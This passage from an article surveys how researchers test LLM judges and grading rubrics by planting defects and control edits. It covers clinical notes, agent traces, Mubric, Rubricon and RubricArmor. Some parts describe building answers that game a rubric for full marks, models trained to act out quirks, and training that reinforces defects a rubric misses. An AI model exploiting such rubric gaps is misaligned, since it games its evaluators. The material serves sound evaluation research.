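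Doctors may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That study used a different task and different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Missing findings and missing parts of diagrams

A study of radiology reports found a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities and Anatomies*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 add one to three false findings to correct reports, or remove one to three real ones. The judges compared each altered report with the original and counted the errors. They caught most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one.

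With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the number of errors reported correlated more strongly with the number planted for false findings (rank correlation 0.87 to 0.91) than for missing ones (about 0.75). As with GPT-4 Turbo, omissions were harder to detect than false statements even when the judge had the complete original.

Some of the low counts may not be the judges' errors. GPT-4.1 checked that each altered report was medically plausible, but Bologna and colleagues describe no check that GPT-4.1 had removed exactly as many findings as they asked for. If it removed two instead of three, a judge that reported two was right. A judge might also count one deleted sentence as one error when the sentence contained two findings. The study has no control edits, so it gives no false alarm rate.

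The gap also disappeared when Bologna and colleagues tested the judges on errors that nobody had planted. Experts had counted the errors in a set of chest X-ray reports by hand, and the judges' counts correlated with theirs at 0.52 to 0.59 for both false and missing findings.

Delcourt and colleagues tested judges on class diagrams, which show the concepts (classes) in a software system, their attributes and the relations between classes. Each judge compared a diagram with a written description of the system and listed the problems it found. The researchers made 547 faulty diagrams and tried three models as judges, each with two prompts. The table shows how often the judges noticed that a class or an attribute was missing or did not belong.

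| Edit to the diagram | Class | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 73% | 62% |
| Added, plausible but not in the description | 77% | 77% |
| Added, a technical detail that does not belong | 87% | 93% |
| Added, from an unrelated field | 96% | 98% |

Omissions seem somewhat harder to detect than additions, but much of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from how odd the additions were. Almost any judge will object if a library system's diagram contains something from an unrelated field. When the additions were plausible, judges noticed a missing class nearly as often as an extra one, though the gap for attributes was 15 points. Any comparison of this kind depends on how obvious the tester makes the false content.

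A program decided whether a judge's complaint matched the planted defect, and in a hand-checked sample about 86 percent of its matches were right. The study doesn't report false alarm rates by type of edit. Overall, gpt-5.3-codex caught as many planted defects as gpt-5-mini, but 64 percent of the problems it reported in unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 36 percent for gpt-5-mini.

### Skipped steps in an agent's work

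Ghafouri planted 416 faults in the records of agents working with hospital data and compared three ways of catching them. Each record shows what the agent did, step by step. The benchmark's own grader compares answers with a key and checks the orders that the agent placed. A separate rule-based checker looks for details such as the right patient, the right dose and the required laboratory checks. The third method was a panel of six open-weight language models, which received the whole record. The table shows the detection rates.

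| Planted fault | Runs | Grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
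| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader had the best overall rate, 91 percent, but missed every skipped laboratory check because it does not examine what the agent did before placing an order. Its overall rate therefore depends on how many skipped checks Ghafouri planted. With 120 instead of 38, the rate would have been 76 percent. The checker's overall rate also depends on the mix of faults, because the checker had no rule that could catch a wrong clinical code.

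Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97 percent of the faults without using the answer key. That is a good reason to combine them, but the study does not give their combined false alarm rate. The grader and the checker had already passed every correct run, so only the judges could raise false alarms on those runs. Individual judges flagged between 1 and 14 percent of them.

The judges' results are almost the reverse of those for clinical notes. On average, they caught 95 percent of the skipped checks but only 49 percent of the misreported values, which are false statements that the record contradicts. The figure for skipped checks is somewhat inflated by false alarms. After subtracting the false alarm rate on the matching correct runs, Ghafouri found a difference of at most 0.74 for skipped checks, so the judges must have flagged at least a fifth of those correct runs too.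 The difference for misreported values was 0.45, so skipped checks were still easier to catch.

Majority voting lowered the judges' detection rate for misreported values from 49 to 35 percent. Voting helps when most judges are right about a case, but here most of them usually missed the same misreported value. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty run, and nine acknowledged that the value contradicted the record. In those nine cases, a clearer rule about what counts as unsafe may help the judge more than better error detection would.

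The judges' performance depended heavily on what they were shown. When they saw the agent's actions without the hospital system's responses, they had nothing to compare a reported value with. Adding the responses improved their discrimination on misreported values by 0.64. Adding the agent's own reasoning then reduced it by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value look better supported. A clinical safety checklist, the closest thing in this study to a rubric, changed the results by no more than 0.06 in either direction compared with more general instructions.

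Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. Nine is a small sample, but these overdoses were among the most dangerous defects in the test.

### What the judge sees and what it has to check

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, examined the role of the judge's view more closely, using a simulated customer support desk. To handle each refund request correctly, a script verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, checked eligibility, issued the refund or passed the case on, and replied. Mohammadi made 300 faulty copies of these runs, 50 for each of six faults, and also had the judges assess 100 correct runs. The main judge was Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small model, and its instructions included the procedure the agent had to follow.

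Four of the faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so these rates had no connection with the faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that ran the model, the rates fell to between 20 and 26 percent, although the judge was reading the same text.

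The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. In 50 of the 200, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility. In half of those 50, it also refunded the wrong amount, which gave the judge a second clue, but the judge flagged the other half too.

Seeing the steps was necessary but not always enough, because detection also depended on the judge's instructions. In another condition, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. The judge still caught every skipped eligibility check. But when the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy, the judge caught only 6 of 50 cases, compared with all 50 when it was told to check each step. This fault is also an omission, because reading the policy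 was a required step.

The judge was much worse at noticing invented promises. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added a false sentence to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge that checked each step flagged 9 of the 50. In 11 of the 41 runs it missed, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. The 18 percent average is not very meaningful because the test used only four different sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, in all 8 of its runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

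The most likely reason judges catch skipped steps easily but miss facts omitted from clinical notes is that the list of steps is short and clear. The support desk's procedure has about six steps, which the judge can check one by one. A medical consultation contains dozens of facts that might belong in the note, and the judge has to work out which ones matter before it can notice that one is missing. Fox and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their judges improved when they listed the facts before checking them. None of these studies tested it directly by giving the same judge the same agent record with and without the written procedure.

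The low detection rates for false statements in the two agent studies are harder to interpret. Fox and colleagues' judges noticed most added or altered statements, while Mohammadi's missed most of the invented promises and Ghafouri's missed half of the misreported values. Both agent studies used open models, some small, and neither tried a leading one. Mohammadi also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, correct or not, so it was useless as a judge. A stronger model might catch the false statements as well as the skipped steps.

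Rule-based programs fail more predictably. Mohammadi's program caught every case of four faults and none of the other two, because it had no rules for the missed policy check or the wording of the reply. He later wrote a rule that required the steps in the proper order, and it caught all 50 runs in which the agent had not read the policy. But when a language model ran the support desk instead of the script, the new rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules had passed. The script always followed the same order, so the original test could not have shown how strict the new rule was.

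### Whole models as the bad examples

A tester can also make a whole model misbehave, rather than degrade single outputs, and check whether an evaluation separates it from the ordinary version. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. To test the tool, Anthropic instructed models to act out ten different quirks and compared them with its ordinary Claude models.

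Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. Human reviewers found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so this result does not count against Bloom. A manipulation check before the test would have caught the problem.

Telling two models apart is easier than detecting single defects. Suppose a quirk appears in 80 percent of the altered model's conversations and 5 percent of the ordinary model's. The judge catches the quirk only 30 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the conversations without it. It would then flag about 24 percent of the altered model's conversations and 3 percent of the ordinary model's. With enough conversations, that difference would clearly separate the models, even though the judge missed most instances of the quirk.

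## How are missed defects used to repair a rubric?

When a planted defect does not lower the score, the rubric may have no criterion that covers it, the judge may misapply the criterion that does, or the judge may apply it correctly but take off too few points to matter. Each problem needs its own repair. For example, if the rubric already has a criterion about doses but the judge never checks the numbers in an answer, adding a second one will not help.

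### Why the score did not fall

To find out why a defect was missed, the tester needs the score on each criterion. Before looking at the scores, someone who knows the subject reads the rubric and marks the criteria that the planted defect violates. The tester then compares the judge's verdicts on those criteria for the base and degraded outputs.

| Cause | Does a criterion cover the defect? | Verdict on that criterion | Repair |
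|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | No | None to compare | Add a criterion |
| Misapplied criterion | Yes | Stays the same | Reword the criterion or change how it is checked |
| Weight too small | Yes | Falls, but the total barely moves | Raise the weight, or fail any output that fails this criterion |

The paracetamol rubric gives five points for the dose and limit, three for the warning about cold remedies and two for plain language. Suppose its pass mark is 7. The answer without the warning scores 7, so it passes. The problem is the warning's weight. Rewording the criterion wouldn't help, because the judge already gave no points for the warning.

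*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers with low confidence scores. The researchers planted 60 errors in which the query calculated the wrong kind of summary figure, such as a sum instead of an average. The judge flagged 58 of them, but 11 of those 58 answers still passed because the judge's objection only halved one term in a weighted average.

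Weights can also determine which of two answers wins. In a travel-planning example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one answer beats another by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under a different set, even though the verdict on every criterion stays the same.

When a judge misapplies a criterion, the wording or the judge may be at fault. To find out which, a few people can apply the criterion as written to the degraded output. If they disagree, the wording is probably too vague, and if they all mark the output as failing, the judge is at fault. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists some clear judge errors. In one, the criterion required text in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because it matched the language of the user's request.

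A program that detects the language would fix that, while better wording might not. *RubricEval* (2026) suggests rule-based checks for formatting criteria, which all four judges in its error analysis often got wrong. The judge's explanation is also worth reading, because some of Ghafouri's judges identified an error and still passed the output.

A missing criterion is harder to fix than it looks, because a rubric can't include everything. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which builds rubrics for legal work, finds that choosing which criteria to keep limits language models more than thinking of them does.

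### Mubric: repairing a rubric with planted defects

Software engineers check their tests in a similar way, called mutation testing. They put bugs into a working program and run the tests, and any bug that goes undetected shows where the tests are weak. Yang and colleagues apply this idea to rubrics in Mubric, the system that planted the false claim about sesame oil in a tahini recipe.

To build their list of defects, they took 1,000 tasks, each with a better and a worse response, and had a language model explain what was wrong with the worse one. The model grouped the flaws into 201 "mutation operators". Each operator specifies a type of change, the quality it harms, when it applies and how to make the edit. One, for example, makes a step in an argument invalid but leaves the conclusion alone. For a new task, Mubric then goes through seven steps:

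1. The judge model drafts a rubric from the task description alone.
2. Another model writes a reference response, which serves as the base output.
3. A selector model chooses the operators that suit this response.
4. Mubric applies each operator separately, and a verifier model discards any edited response in which the defect is absent or harmless.
5. The judge scores the reference and the degraded responses, giving each criterion 0 to 4 points and each response a weighted total out of 100. A defect counts as caught if the total falls by at least 8 points or any one criterion falls by at least 2. If neither happens, the judge scores the case three more times and the majority decides.
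6. A refiner model receives the defects that got through. It can add a criterion, reword one or change a weight, and it has to write general requirements instead of rules about one edited response.
7. The judge scores the same degraded responses with the revised rubric. Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalises the defects better.

The tahini rubric had criteria for the ingredients and steps but none for whether the explanations were true, so both versions of the recipe scored 100. The refiner added a criterion against false claims, and the degraded recipe's score fell to 87.5. Part of that drop came from a revised criterion about quantities, on which the degraded recipe lost a point even though its quantities had not changed.

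Another task was to estimate how many words people speak each day. The planted defect changed the result of 130 × 60 from 7,800 to 78,000 but didn't change the final estimate. The rubric already had a criterion against major calculation errors, but the judge gave the answer full marks on it, and did so again in all three repeat scorings. After the refiner reworded the criterion to cover intermediate calculations, the judge gave the answer 0 out of 4.

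Mubric is less likely to detect a weight that is too small. If a criterion's score falls from 4 to 0, the defect counts as caught, even if the total falls by only one point. In one test, Yang and colleagues varied the threshold for the total from 4 to 16 points and found no change in the accuracy of the finished rubrics. This suggests that the threshold for single criteria usually determines whether a defect counts as caught.

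The evaluation of Mubric used 703 tasks from two benchmarks, RubricBench and RM-Bench, covering science, programming, instruction following and chat. Each task comes with a preferred and a less preferred response, and a rubric succeeds if the preferred one scores higher. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote rubrics and judged responses. Mubric's rubrics succeeded 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for the best of six existing methods.

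About three fifths of that gain came from the chat tasks in RM-Bench, which were less than a fifth of the total. Ties apparently count as failures, which may explain why most of the existing methods scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of Mubric's gain may therefore come from breaking ties, but the study does not report how many there were.

To see which parts of the method matter, the team removed or replaced them one at a time, using only Gemini.

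| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draft rubric without repair | 47.9% |
| Repair without planted defects | 45.4% |
| Repair with defects invented for each task | 44.2% |
| Full Mubric | 51.8% |

The full method beat the unrepaired draft by 27 tasks out of 703, a modest improvement for which the study gives no significance test. The refiner, GPT-5.4, is a stronger model than the judge, but it made the rubrics worse when it revised them without seeing any missed defects, so the gain does not come simply from using a stronger model. Revising with defects that a model had invented for each task made the rubrics worse still, so poor feedback seems to be worse than none.

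### Rubricon: the weakest answer that meets every criterion

Even a list of 201 defects can reveal only the kinds of gap it covers. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) start from the rubric instead. In a step called negative probing, they give a language model the task and the rubric and ask for the weakest plausible response that still satisfies every criterion. A second model, which sees the task and the response but not the rubric, lists concrete problems. A third model writes new criteria for any problems the rubric does not cover.

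The paracetamol rubric would give full marks to an answer with the right dose, the right limit, the warning about cold remedies and this advice: "If it's the worst headache of your life, take the full dose and lie down." The advice is dangerous because a sudden, very severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Someone planting defects in the original answer might never think of adding it, because that answer does not mention severe headaches. Negative probing can also combine many small weaknesses, such as vague or evasive passages, that would hardly be worth planting one by one.

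Missed defects matter most when developers use a rubric to train a model. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model may learn to write answers with the same defects.

Negative probing is one step in a longer procedure. Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates GPT-5.1's responses from those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. It then adds criteria in four steps and removes misleading ones. To measure progress, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight models with Rubricon's rubric and with an expert-written one. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over four benchmarks.

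| After this step | Correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Adding requirements stated in the task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Looking for gaps in an ideal response | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Negative probing produced the largest gain in correlation of any step. The number of criteria alone cannot explain this gain, because the previous two steps added a total of four criteria without improving the correlation. About half of the gain came from one benchmark of finance and law questions. A second round of additions and removals raised the correlation to 0.428, which is still well short of close agreement with the experts.

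Rubricon relies on the model that writes the weak response to check that the response meets every criterion. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Mubric's) uses separate checks. An attack succeeds only if the judge gives the weak response full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair succeeds only if the response then loses marks and a reviewer model finds the rubric's other valid criteria intact. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric misses the error because it checks only the capital.

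The RubricArmor team also tried repairing rubrics from descriptions of possible defects, without writing or checking a response. Average accuracy on nine test sets was 71.7 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired rubrics and 77.1 percent for the full method. On one set, accuracy was more than five points lower than with no repair. The researchers suspect that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise good responses.

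These accuracy figures are not comparable with Mubric's because *RubricArmor* gives half credit for ties. TICK, an existing method, scored 67 percent on chat tasks from RM-Bench in the RubricArmor study and 33 percent in the Mubric study. The teams used different models, but the size of the gap suggests that the treatment of ties explains much of it.

### RIFT: damaging the rubric instead of the answer

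*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* plants faults in rubrics to test methods of diagnosing them. Its taxonomy, RIFT, has nine faults, including missing criteria, subjective language, duplicated criteria, criteria that are easy to game and badly set weights. The researchers started with 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and technical tasks. They introduced eight of the faults, one at a time, into every rubric at a medium level of damage, which gave 480 faulty rubrics. They repeated this at a lower and a higher level for 15 of the tasks, which added 240 for a total of 720. They tested badly set weights separately.

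They then calculated 17 measures for each rubric, such as how many members of a panel consider each criterion essential. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the planted fault 75 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified it 56.7 percent of the time by reading the rubric. The comparison favors the classifier, which used the difference between the damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only one version. Someone repairing a real rubric has no clean original to compare it with, so the classifier would probably be less accurate in practice.

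In the experiment, merging several criteria into one raised one of the measures of relevance, even though merging makes a rubric worse. An automatic repair procedure designed to maximise this measure would therefore tend to merge criteria that should stay separate.

The researchers also compared the weights in the original rubrics with the panel's votes. They could calculate a correlation for 48 rubrics, and in 10 of them it was negative, meaning criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. Under those rubrics, an answer could fail an important requirement and still score well.

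However, the panel consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, not human experts. Several of the ten negative correlations may also be due to chance. If weights and votes were unrelated, the rank correlation for a rubric with $n$ criteria would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.30 for a dozen criteria. The published statistics imply that the correlations varied by about this much around an average of 0.195. These ten rubrics are good candidates for human review, but the result does not establish that experts weighted a fifth of the rubrics backwards.

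Another measure, failure score retention, shows how cheaply an answer can fail something essential. When all the weights are positive, it is

$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \frac{w_{\min}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight on any essential criterion. If the dose and the warning are the essential parts of the paracetamol rubric, the result is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. For the expert-written rubrics, the average was 0.95. In a typical rubric of this kind, an answer could fail an essential requirement and keep 95 percent of the points. Some of this is unavoidable in a long rubric, where many criteria dilute one another, so it may be better to fail such answers outright than to keep adjusting the weights.

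### How repairs can make a rubric unfair

A repair that helps a rubric catch a defect can also make it fail good answers. Suppose the paracetamol rubric misses the incorrect daily limit of 8,000 mg, and the tester adds the criterion "gives a daily limit of 4,000 mg". The rubric now catches the defect, but a judge that applies the criterion literally might also fail an answer that says "no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours", which is the same limit. Mubric's retest could miss this problem because the only good answer it uses is the reference response.

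In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found signs of a related problem. They trained a small language model to write rubrics that steer a judge towards the preferred response, then annotated 80 rubrics from before the training and 80 from after, without knowing which were which. The share of over-constrained rubrics, which contain a requirement beyond the scope of the task, rose from 12.5 to 18.8 percent. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that the model sometimes adds such requirements to sharpen the difference between responses.

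The explanation is plausible, but the increase was only from 10 rubrics to 15, which could easily be due to chance. The training also improved the rubrics overall. The share with no errors rose from 35 to 52.5 percent, and the number of ambiguous ones fell from 27 to 4.

In one of Rubricon's examples, a user asked how to help a friend whose throat was swelling after eating peanuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it could be. The physicians' rubric favored Claude's response, but Rubricon had added an unnecessary criterion against stating the diagnosis with certainty, which helped put Gemini's response ahead. Rubricon's final step removed the criterion and restored the physicians' order.

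Removing criteria is risky too. In the same example, Rubricon dropped a criterion against telling the user that the situation could safely be managed at home, because a weak response could easily satisfy it. But a criterion that almost every response satisfies can still catch a rare and dangerous mistake. Other criteria, such as telling the user to call emergency services, would probably penalise the same mistake, and the tester can check by planting the false reassurance in a good answer and scoring it with the shortened rubric.

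In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for unfair criteria directly by collecting several attempts at the same spreadsheet task and checking whether the criteria that many attempts fail are at fault, or the attempts themselves. When they repaired rubrics using attempts from three different models, AI reviewers judged that 11 of 19 repairs improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. Some of the bad repairs changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement between models does not prove that a criterion is unfair.

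The best protection against a faulty repair is to score a varied set of sound answers and some control edits before and after each repair. If more of them lose points afterwards, the tester should review the new criteria before accepting the repair.

### Why some defect types should be held out

A repaired rubric will usually catch the defects that prompted the repair, because the tester revised it until it did. Mubric's retest on the same degraded responses is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to keep a revision, but it does not show that the rubric can catch other defects. Hasanbeig and colleagues checked their repairs on the same outputs they later graded, so they describe the results as evidence for the mechanism, not as a gain on held-out outputs.

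Planting the same types of defect in new answers is a better test, but it is still too easy. A criterion about daily limits may catch every wrong limit and still miss an invented study or a missing warning. To find out whether the rubric catches types of defect it wasn't repaired for, the tester has to keep some types out of the repair process.

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) trains a program on planted defects to find faulty data from ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN. The program found 17.9 percent of defects of types left out of its training, while a simpler scan found 24.5 percent. When half of the training defects came from broad, generic kinds of failure, the program found 33.8 percent.

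This result offers some support for writing repairs as general requirements, as Mubric's refiner has to do, although rubrics are not trained detectors. The physicists also point out that the defect types they left out shared broad mechanisms with the generic defects, so they were not entirely new to the program. Similarly, if a tester repairs a rubric using answers with wrong daily limits and holds out answers with wrong single doses, one criterion about dosing could catch both. Closely related types therefore belong on the same side of the split.

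The invented results below show what a held-out test can reveal.

| Share penalised | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defect types used in the repair | 50% | 90% |
| Held-out defect types | 50% | 58% |
| Sound answers | 5% | 15% |

The rubric appears to have improved much on the defect types used in the repair. On the held-out types, the detection rate rose by 8 points, but the false alarm rate rose by 10. The rubric has therefore become stricter on new kinds of defect, but no better at telling bad answers from good ones.

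Yang and colleagues evaluated Mubric on pairs of responses that they had not used for repairs. This guards against overfitting to particular edits, but it does not show which types of defect the rubrics still miss. They could find out by using some of their operators for repair and others for testing, for example by repairing rubrics with fabrications and broken logic and then testing them on omissions.

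The tester should choose the held-out defect types before starting repairs, because afterward it is tempting to pick types the rubric already catches. If the tester later revises the rubric in response to a held-out defect, that type no longer counts as held out, and the next final test needs a new one.

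## Can a rubric pass the test for the wrong reason?

A rubric can penalise every held-out defect even if the judge has detected none of them. Making an answer worse often also changes its length, fluency, formatting or style, and a judge that penalises one of these side effects will still score the degraded answer lower.

Omissions show this most clearly because they also shorten the answer. Suppose the paracetamol answer has 80 words, including a 20-word warning about cold remedies and 20 words of friendly closing remarks. One judge checks for the warning, and another takes points off short answers. The scores below are invented.

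| Version of the answer | Words | Judge that checks for the warning | Judge that prefers long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base output | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Warning removed | 60 | 7 | 7 |
| Closing remarks removed | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| Warning replaced with more closing remarks | 80 | 7 | 10 |

On the usual test alone, shown in the first two rows, both judges seem to have caught the omission. The control edit in the third row shows that one judge prefers long answers, because it takes off three points when some pleasantries are removed. In the fourth row, the same judge gives full marks to an answer without its safety warning.

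### Side effects in existing test sets

HaluEval contains correct answers and deliberately false ones that ChatGPT wrote when asked to hallucinate. In the question-answering part, according to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. By the same paper's figures, a program that labelled every answer of 25 characters or more as false would catch 95 percent of the false answers and wrongly flag 10 percent of the correct ones. The PDSQI-9 comparison had a similar weakness, because its worse summaries came from weaker models as well as worse prompts.

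False answers can also be longer when nobody planted the errors, as *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports for the model Mistral. The paper finds that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. Length is therefore sometimes a real but crude sign of error, although a language model labelled those answers and may have been harder on the long ones. A judge still can't rely on length, because false answers in HaluEval are longer than correct ones, while an answer with a missing warning is shorter.

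*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detection methods, many of which read a model's internal activity, with a baseline that used only the wording of the answers. The baseline's AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal set and 0.71 on MedHallu, the medical set from which Farrow and colleagues removed about half the pairs. On two sets of freely written model answers, the baseline fell to about 0.5, and most of the detection methods did little better than chance. The baseline's high scores somewhat exaggerate how well a judge could do from wording alone, because the baseline compares wording with a reference answer, which a judge doesn't normally have. The freely written answers may also be harder to assess for other reasons.

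Fluency is a subtler cue than length. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared judges' scores with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On criteria such as fluency, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for the scores that models gave when prompted. Detailed instructions made little difference. Across all criteria, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion and 0.469 when it included the full rubric.

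Those models are old, but the result suggests that a judge can agree with people partly by rewarding text that sounds natural. A planted error can make text sound less natural. For example, 8,000 mg is a less likely figure than 4,000 mg in an answer about paracetamol. An improbable number is a fair sign of error when the fact is well known, but a judge that relied on improbability would also penalise correct answers that were unusual.

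### How much do irrelevant features change a score?

A scoring system can be fairly resistant to side effects. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that grades short written answers about personal and professional skills. For example, a student might read about two friends who disagree over how to run a group project, then suggest how they could have worked together better. GPT-5-series models pick out relevant features of the answer, and a regression formula converts these features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in several ways and rescored them.

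| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill tested | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated, making the answer 77 percent longer | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30 percent of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 40 percent of characters altered | 2.24 |
| Answer matched with another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
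| Answer matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding had almost no effect on the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, repetition changed the average score from an older kind of system by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The newer system also tolerated many spelling errors, as its developers intended, because the test does not measure writing.

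The results for stock phrases and misplaced answers are less reassuring, because the system seems to give some credit for sounding cooperative whether or not the answer fits the situation. Adding one sentence about being "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" raised the average score by 0.17. It also made the scores less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Answers written for a different question that tested the same skill still averaged 2.38, and only 13 percent of them got the lowest possible score.

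Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. They also report average scores but not how many individual answers kept their score. Padding could have raised some scores and lowered others without changing the average.

### Measuring stability and sensitivity together

A tester needs both control edits and planted defects to distinguish a judge that notices defects from one that reacts to side effects of the edits. Chen and colleagues summarise the results with $S$, the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after a control edit, and $R$, the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that matters.

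Neither probability is worth much alone. A judge that never changes its verdict would look perfect in a test made up of control edits, and one that always changes it would look perfect in a test made up of planted defects. More generally, if a judge changes its verdict with probability $p$ whatever the edit, then $S = 1 - p$ and $R = p$. The quantity

$$S + R - 1 = R - (1 - S)$$

is therefore zero for every judge whose reactions have nothing to do with what changed, and 1 for a perfect judge.

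This is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, as in Ghafouri's paired discrimination. It can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, although Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can. It doesn't show whether a judge with a middling result misses defects or raises false alarms, which is a good reason to report $S$ and $R$ as well.

The experiment edited scientific claims in two ways. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". Strength edits made a claim more confident by removing "may", adding "substantially" or dropping the conditions of the original observation. Separate model families wrote, checked and judged the edits, and people decided which version claimed too much.

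The judges graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts so that $S$ was at least 0.90 for every judge. Without this constraint, a judge that changes its verdict readily would have looked more sensitive than a cautious one.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$, all edits | $R$, scope | $R$, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
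| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

The judges varied widely around the averages of 0.945 and 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to more than half of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout to fewer than a tenth. Most of these judges are small or inexpensive models, so the leading models may well do better. The way the judges gave their grades also affected the results, because a judge whose grades cluster on a few values will miss many small changes. GLM-4.7 Flash used at least seven different grades, but most of them so rarely that Chen and colleagues had only two usable cut-offs for it.

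All seven judges reacted more often to changes in a claim's scope than to changes in its strength, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. On average they noticed 44.5 percent of strengthened quantifiers but only 21 percent of removed hedges. The difficulty with omissions seems to explain part of this gap, because removing "may" leaves nothing in the text to object to. It can't explain all of the pattern, since the judges noticed dropped conditions (37.9 percent) more often than added intensifiers (23.5 percent). The judges may sometimes have reacted to the size of the edit, because dropping a condition changed the length of a sentence more than any other edit did, by a median of 13 percent.

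The figure for $S$ comes from only 96 control edits, which gives a margin of error of about five points. None of those edits was designed to change length, so the figure is not evidence that the judges ignore length. Chen and colleagues did find only weak correlations, of 0.025 to 0.114, between a sentence's length and its grade.

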